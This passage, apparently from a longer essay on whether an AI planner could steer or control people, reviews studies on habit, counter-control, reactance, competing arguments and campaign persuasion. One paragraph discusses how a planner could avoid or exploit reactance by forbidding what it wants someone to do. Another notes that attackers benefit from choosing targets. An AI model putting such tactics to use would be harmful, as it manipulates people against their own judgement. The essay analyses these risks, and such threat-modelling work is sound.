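Home energy reports, which are letters comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours', provide some evidence that repetition can have lasting effects. According to Conti and colleagues, after repeated reports stop, their effect fades by only 10 to 20% a year, perhaps because people have formed habits. But the reports typically cut electricity use by only about 2%, and saving electricity saves the household money. The slow fading therefore doesn't show that repetition could produce a large change in something people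 care about keeping.

### Counter-control and reactance

People can also work against steering, which Skinner called counter-control. A pupil whose teacher threatens detention might stay at home or threaten to complain. There has been little systematic research on how often this happens.

Psychologists have studied reactance more than counter-control. Reactance, a term the American psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1966, is the urge to restore a freedom that someone is threatening. This urge is one motive for the behaviour called counter-control.

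In *American Graffiti* (1976), Pennebaker and Sanders put up signs in university toilets that asked people not to write on the walls. A stern order from a senior official attracted more graffiti than a polite request from a junior one. Reactance can also make a forbidden thing more attractive. When Miami banned detergents containing phosphates, Mazis, Settle and Leslie compared shoppers there with shoppers in Tampa, where the detergents were still legal. They reported in *Elimination of Phosphate Detergents and Psychological Reactance* (1973) that Miami shoppers rated the banned detergents as more effective. (The researchers did not choose at random which city had the ban, so other differences could have contributed.)

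However, a planner can often avoid provoking reactance. Carpenter (2013) combined 42 experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the "But You Are Free" Compliance-Gaining Technique*. In most settings, telling people they were free to refuse a request made them more likely to agree to it. A planner with a good response model could even use reactance by forbidding what it wanted someone to do. It would have to predict that person's reaction correctly, because some people would obey the prohibition.

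People don't always resist influence they know about. Conti and colleagues cite evidence that nudges work about as well when people know about them. Whether people already wanted the option a nudge favours matters more. So reactance is a weak defence against steering people find agreeable, but a stronger one against the unwelcome acts that arbitrary control requires.

### Other people's influence

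Most persuasion experiments present only one side of an issue, but outside them people also hear from relatives, colleagues, journalists and rival campaigns. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman tested how competing arguments affect opinions on issues such as urban growth. A strong argument on one side moved opinions, but when people also received a strong argument on the other side, the effects largely cancelled out. Repeating a weak argument did not make it as effective as a strong one.

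Election campaigns are an extreme case of competition. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact such as doorstep visits, phone calls and leaflets. Their best estimate was that, on average, contact had no effect on which candidate Americans chose in a general election. Most voters already had a party, and both parties were campaigning. Campaigns did better when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked to identify voters who might change their minds. This supports the point that attackers benefit from choosing their targets.

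Some early contact also had an effect, but it faded before election day. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues found something similar when they randomised television advertising for the governor of Texas. The advertisements raised support strongly at first, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week.

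AI systems could add to the competition for influence. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* expects that if AI makes everyone more persuasive, more people will compete and power will spread out. Another reply is that a few companies own the expensive computers and could use them to concentrate power instead. The outcome for an individual may depend on whether they hear from several systems with different aims or only one. A person who gets their news, advice and companionship from the same chatbot has already removed some of that competition without anyone isolating them.
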